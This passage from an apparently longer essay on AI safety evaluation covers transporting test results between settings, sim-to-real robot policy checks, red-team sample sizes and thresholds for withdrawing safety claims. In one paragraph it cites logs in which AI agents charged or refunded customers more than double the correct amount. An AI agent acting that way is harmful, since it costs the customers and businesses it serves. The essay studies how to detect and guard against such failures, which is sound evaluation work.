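0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 8% = 5%

The agent is exactly as safe as before on each kind of task, but the overall rate is two and a half times as high.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this kind of calculation is valid. They call the problem transportability: whether researchers can take an effect measured in an experiment on one population and calculate it for another population that they can only observe. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the researchers want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The formula is

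P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over all z

The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula averages the Los Angeles results by age group, using New York's ages as the weights. For the office agent, x is the use of the agent, y is an unsafe action and z is the type of task. (Weighted conformal prediction applies a similar idea to a robot's safety margin.)

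To decide whether the formula applies, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a square marker pointing to each variable that might be determined differently in the two places. In the simplest version of the example, the only marker points to age. By leaving the outcome unmarked, researchers assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

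For the office agent, leaving the marker off "unsafe action" means assuming that a multi-party task in the customer's office is as risky as one in the test. If the customer also gives the agent access to a payment system, that assumption is doubtful, and the 5% is no longer a reliable estimate. If every variable needs a marker, no test result can be transferred to the new setting.

To draw the diagram, researchers have to state their assumptions precisely. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a general warning sounds prudent, while a precise assumption invites criticism. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a mechanical procedure that takes the finished diagram and finds a correct formula for transferring the result whenever one exists.

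The data alone can't show which diagram is right, because different diagrams can fit the same figures. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers have different skills. The trial's result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, but it needs adjusting if they are older.

The same problem could arise with the office agent. Suppose the company sorted its tasks by length because nobody had counted the parties involved. In the test, 80% of long tasks involved several parties, which gave long tasks an unsafe rate of 6.5%. If only 30% of the customer's long tasks involve several parties, the true rate for those long tasks is 2.75%. Weighting by length would give a wrong answer because it would still use the 6.5% rate.

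The system itself can also change the mix of cases it faces. In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, z is a biological marker that the treatment changes, so the results should be weighted by the marker's distribution among people who received the treatment, not by its ordinary distribution. Similarly, an office agent that copies colleagues into its emails turns simple tasks into multi-party ones, so a survey of the office before the agent was deployed would underestimate the risk.

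Finally, reweighting needs results for every type of task. If the company had tested only simple tasks, it would know that these contribute 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2% to the customer's rate. The multi-party tasks, which make up the other 60%, could contribute anything from 0 to 60 percentage points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 60.2%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* likewise argues that a language model's harm can be common in deployment even if it arises only from requests that are almost absent from the test. The paper compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By its similarity measures, prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may be closer to what real attackers write.

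Even when the tests include a type of task, they may have too few cases to estimate its failure rate precisely. Suppose the company ran 500 tests, of which 100 were multi-party, and 8 of those 100 went wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the multi-party failure rate runs from about 3.5% to 15%. The company tested this type of task least, but it is the customer's most common, so the customer's overall failure rate could be from about 2% to 9%.

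### Comparing simulation with real robots

When engineers can't assume that a system will perform equally well on each type of case in both settings, they have to run some tests in the new one. Robotics researchers often do this by testing the same *policy*, the program that chooses a robot's movements, on the same tasks in simulation and on hardware.

SIMPLER, published in 2024, is an early example of this kind of check for robot arms. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's developers fitted the simulation to the real robot's physical behaviour and edited images to make the simulated and real scenes look alike. The simulation then ranked policies much as the real tests did.

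Researchers score this agreement in several ways, and the scores can differ a lot. Here are invented success rates for three policies.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% |
| B | 55% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. Here it is 0.93, which sounds excellent.
- **Spearman correlation** compares only the rankings. It is 0.5, because the simulation puts B ahead of A.
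- **Mean maximum rank violation** measures how much the wrong rankings matter. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, researchers take each policy, find the others that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and note the largest real difference among them. For A and B this is 10 points and for C it is zero, so the mean is 6.7 points, or 0.067. Zero would be perfect.

A buyer who relied on the Pearson correlation would choose the wrong policy and expect it to succeed 55% of the time. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

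Recent simulators agree closely with reality on these measures. Some are neural networks that generate video of what the robot would see next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over the same 90 sessions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002. Its simulator received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the policy instead responds to each generated image, so an early error in the video can affect everything that follows. RoboWorld's results agreed more closely with a real-world ranking of eight policies as the number of trials grew, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports RoboWorld's correlation as 0.989.

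These correlations are less certain than three decimal places suggest. With six policies, a standard approximation gives 0.983 a 95% interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1. *H2RBench* (2026) compared four methods on each task, which it describes as too few for a stable ranking, so it pooled 16 pairs of methods and tasks. But if some tasks are easy everywhere and others hard everywhere, the pooled correlation can be high even when simulator results don't show which method is better at any one task. The paper also calculates a rank-violation score for each task, which helps guard against this.

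A simulator that ranks policies correctly can also get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Either error is acceptable when a developer is choosing between two policies, but not when someone has promised that a robot will drop at most one load in a hundred, and overestimating success is the worse error in that case.

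Nearly all these comparisons concern whether the robot completed its task. A robot can complete a task while pressing dangerously hard on someone's hand, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't raise the weak grade for contact forces in the robot-arm example.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues developed a method called SureSim that estimates the real success rate itself. It works as follows:

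1. Choose a large set of situations at random from those the robot will face, and simulate all of them.
2. Pick some of these at random and run them on the real robot as well.
3. Average the difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials.
4. Add that difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

Suppose the robot handles 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and another 700 in simulation only. The simulated success rate is 48% over all 760 objects. For the 60 paired objects, it is 50% in simulation and 62% in reality. The estimate is then

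48% + (62% − 50%) = 60%

The real trials alone would have given an estimate of 62%. The method lowers this slightly because the simulation suggests that the 60 objects were a little easier than average. Its confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, even if the simulator is poor.

A poor simulator makes the interval wider. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm, using 60 paired trials for each result. The correlation in the table is between the real and simulated scores of individual trials.

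| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows show the same robot and policy and differ only in that one leaves out the hardest starting position. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulation couldn't predict the small differences between them. An engineer therefore can't measure a simulator's correlation with real results once and rely on it for every test.

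The table also shows why a correlation near 1 between policies doesn't guarantee savings here. A simulator's average scores may rank six policies correctly without predicting which objects one of them will drop. If one policy's real and simulated scores have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the differences between them have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the engineers would do better to use the real trials alone.

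The gains are modest even in the good cases. For the first policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. More simulation would eventually stop helping, because the correction comes from only 60 real trials. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the main method had stopped improving by 5,000.

SureSim assumes that the real objects and the extra simulated ones are sampled from the same distribution, rather than that the simulator is accurate. The experiments met this condition only approximately. The roughly 120 real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from an online library. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects with no real counterpart, but they had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. If the library objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the simulated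 average would be too high, and the paired trials wouldn't reveal it.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to delicate manipulation tasks. Other researchers try to learn more from the real trials by choosing them carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of selecting 100 real trials that differ in camera angle, table height and object position. Hand-picked trials are not a random sample, so the calculation has to correct for how the researchers picked them.

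### How many clean tests are enough

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave, can miss a rare harm, just as replaying old conversations can. If each of n independent tests has a probability p of revealing the harm, the chance that all of them come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this to calculate how large a test must be. The middle column below gives the number of prompts needed to keep the chance of a misleading clean result under 5%. The last column applies a stricter standard, which requires a clean result to cut the odds of the harm rate in the first column, against a rate half as high, by a factor of 100.

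| Harm rate | Under 5% chance of a clean result | Hundredfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to detect a harm that occurs 1% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model has a 59% chance of passing all 520. If it does, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit is worth reporting, but it is too high to be reassuring if the harm is a recipe for a biological weapon.

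Comparing two models takes more data. If an old model has a harm rate of 1%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half that rate.

The prompts in a test set are often variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation within each group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 required for a 1% harm. According to the paper, this adjustment is approximate, and safety reports rarely give the information needed to make it.

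Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose an expert campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But if the campaign breaks an acceptable model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than that one. Testers therefore need to try the attack on both a model known to have the dangerous ability and an acceptable one, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that a failure means much. If the expert adapts each prompt to the last reply, a hundred prompts still count as one trial.

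The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, because developers have published few real ones.

### Deciding in advance what withdraws the claim

The customer's office will change after the agent starts work. The company can prepare for this by turning its estimate into a claim with a limit. If s is the share of multi-party tasks, the expected rate of unsafe actions is

0.5% + 7.5% × s

If the customer accepts at most 6%, the share of multi-party tasks can rise to about 73% before the claim fails. The company can count those tasks every week and restrict the agent when the share reaches, say, 70%, without waiting for something to go wrong.

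Monitoring conditions gives an early warning but covers only the conditions that someone listed. Counting unsafe actions, as safety performance indicators do, is slower but can reveal a cause that nobody expected. The company needs both to notice a change in risk within a task type. If the share of multi-party tasks stays at 60% but unsafe actions rise from 5% to 9%, such a change must have occurred, and the old test results no longer apply.

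Counting unsafe actions also requires detailed records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail score doesn't show how an agent got its result. They cite logs in which agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. For rare and serious actions, they recommend searching the logs in a way that misses as few cases as possible, since people can check a handful of false alarms by hand.

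As with safety performance indicators, the company should fix its threshold in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives one from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result has to raise the odds that it is safe a hundredfold. The last column of the table above gives the size of test needed.

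The response needs planning too. Stopping is an obvious choice for an office agent, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a sudden stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A robot carrying a load may have to put it down before stopping.

Evidence about one configuration may not apply after a change of hardware, software, tools or task, so some changes should end a claim even if nobody has measured their effect. A company can list in advance the changes that require a new test, but AI safety benchmarks generally lack such a list. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, note that people keep citing benchmarks long after the conditions behind them have changed, while software libraries at least have version numbers and notices that a version is out of date. Some of the five benchmark developers they interviewed didn't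 know whether anyone used their work, though five interviews are too few to show how widespread this is. Developers can't tell users they can't identify that a result has been withdrawn, but an expiry date printed on the benchmark itself would reach those users.

### Checks that depend on further conditions

A sceptic could object that the checking never ends, because each check relies on conditions that would also need to be checked. Reweighting assumes that each type of task is equally risky in both settings, SureSim assumes a representative sample, and a monitor needs a working sensor.

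The objection is correct, but the new conditions are often easier to check than the old ones. Engineers would have to validate a simulator's lighting, friction and contact forces for every object to show that it is accurate. They can show that they chose 60 objects at random from a list with just the list and a record of the draw.

When a condition that a check relies on is false, the result doesn't always show it. A poor simulator widens SureSim's interval, so the engineers can see that they have learned little. But if the simulated objects are unrepresentative, the interval may be wrong even though it looks fine. Engineers with limited time should therefore concentrate on the conditions whose failure wouldn't show in the result.

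The same reasoning applies to safeguards that act during use. Suppose the robot arm has a separate device that cuts its power when a person comes too close. Singh and colleagues accept that this can make safety independent of the neural network's judgement, but only if there is separate evidence that the device detects people, reacts in time and stops the arm. If the device uses the same camera as the network, glare can make both fail. If its stop command shares a message queue with the arm's other commands, a blocked queue will hold up the stop command too. Engineers can test for such faults by covering the camera or blocking the queue and seeing whether the arm stops.

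Eventually, someone has to accept a condition that nobody has verified. In Singh and colleagues' format, that condition belongs in the list of remaining risks, where anyone who later wants to rely on the result can find it.
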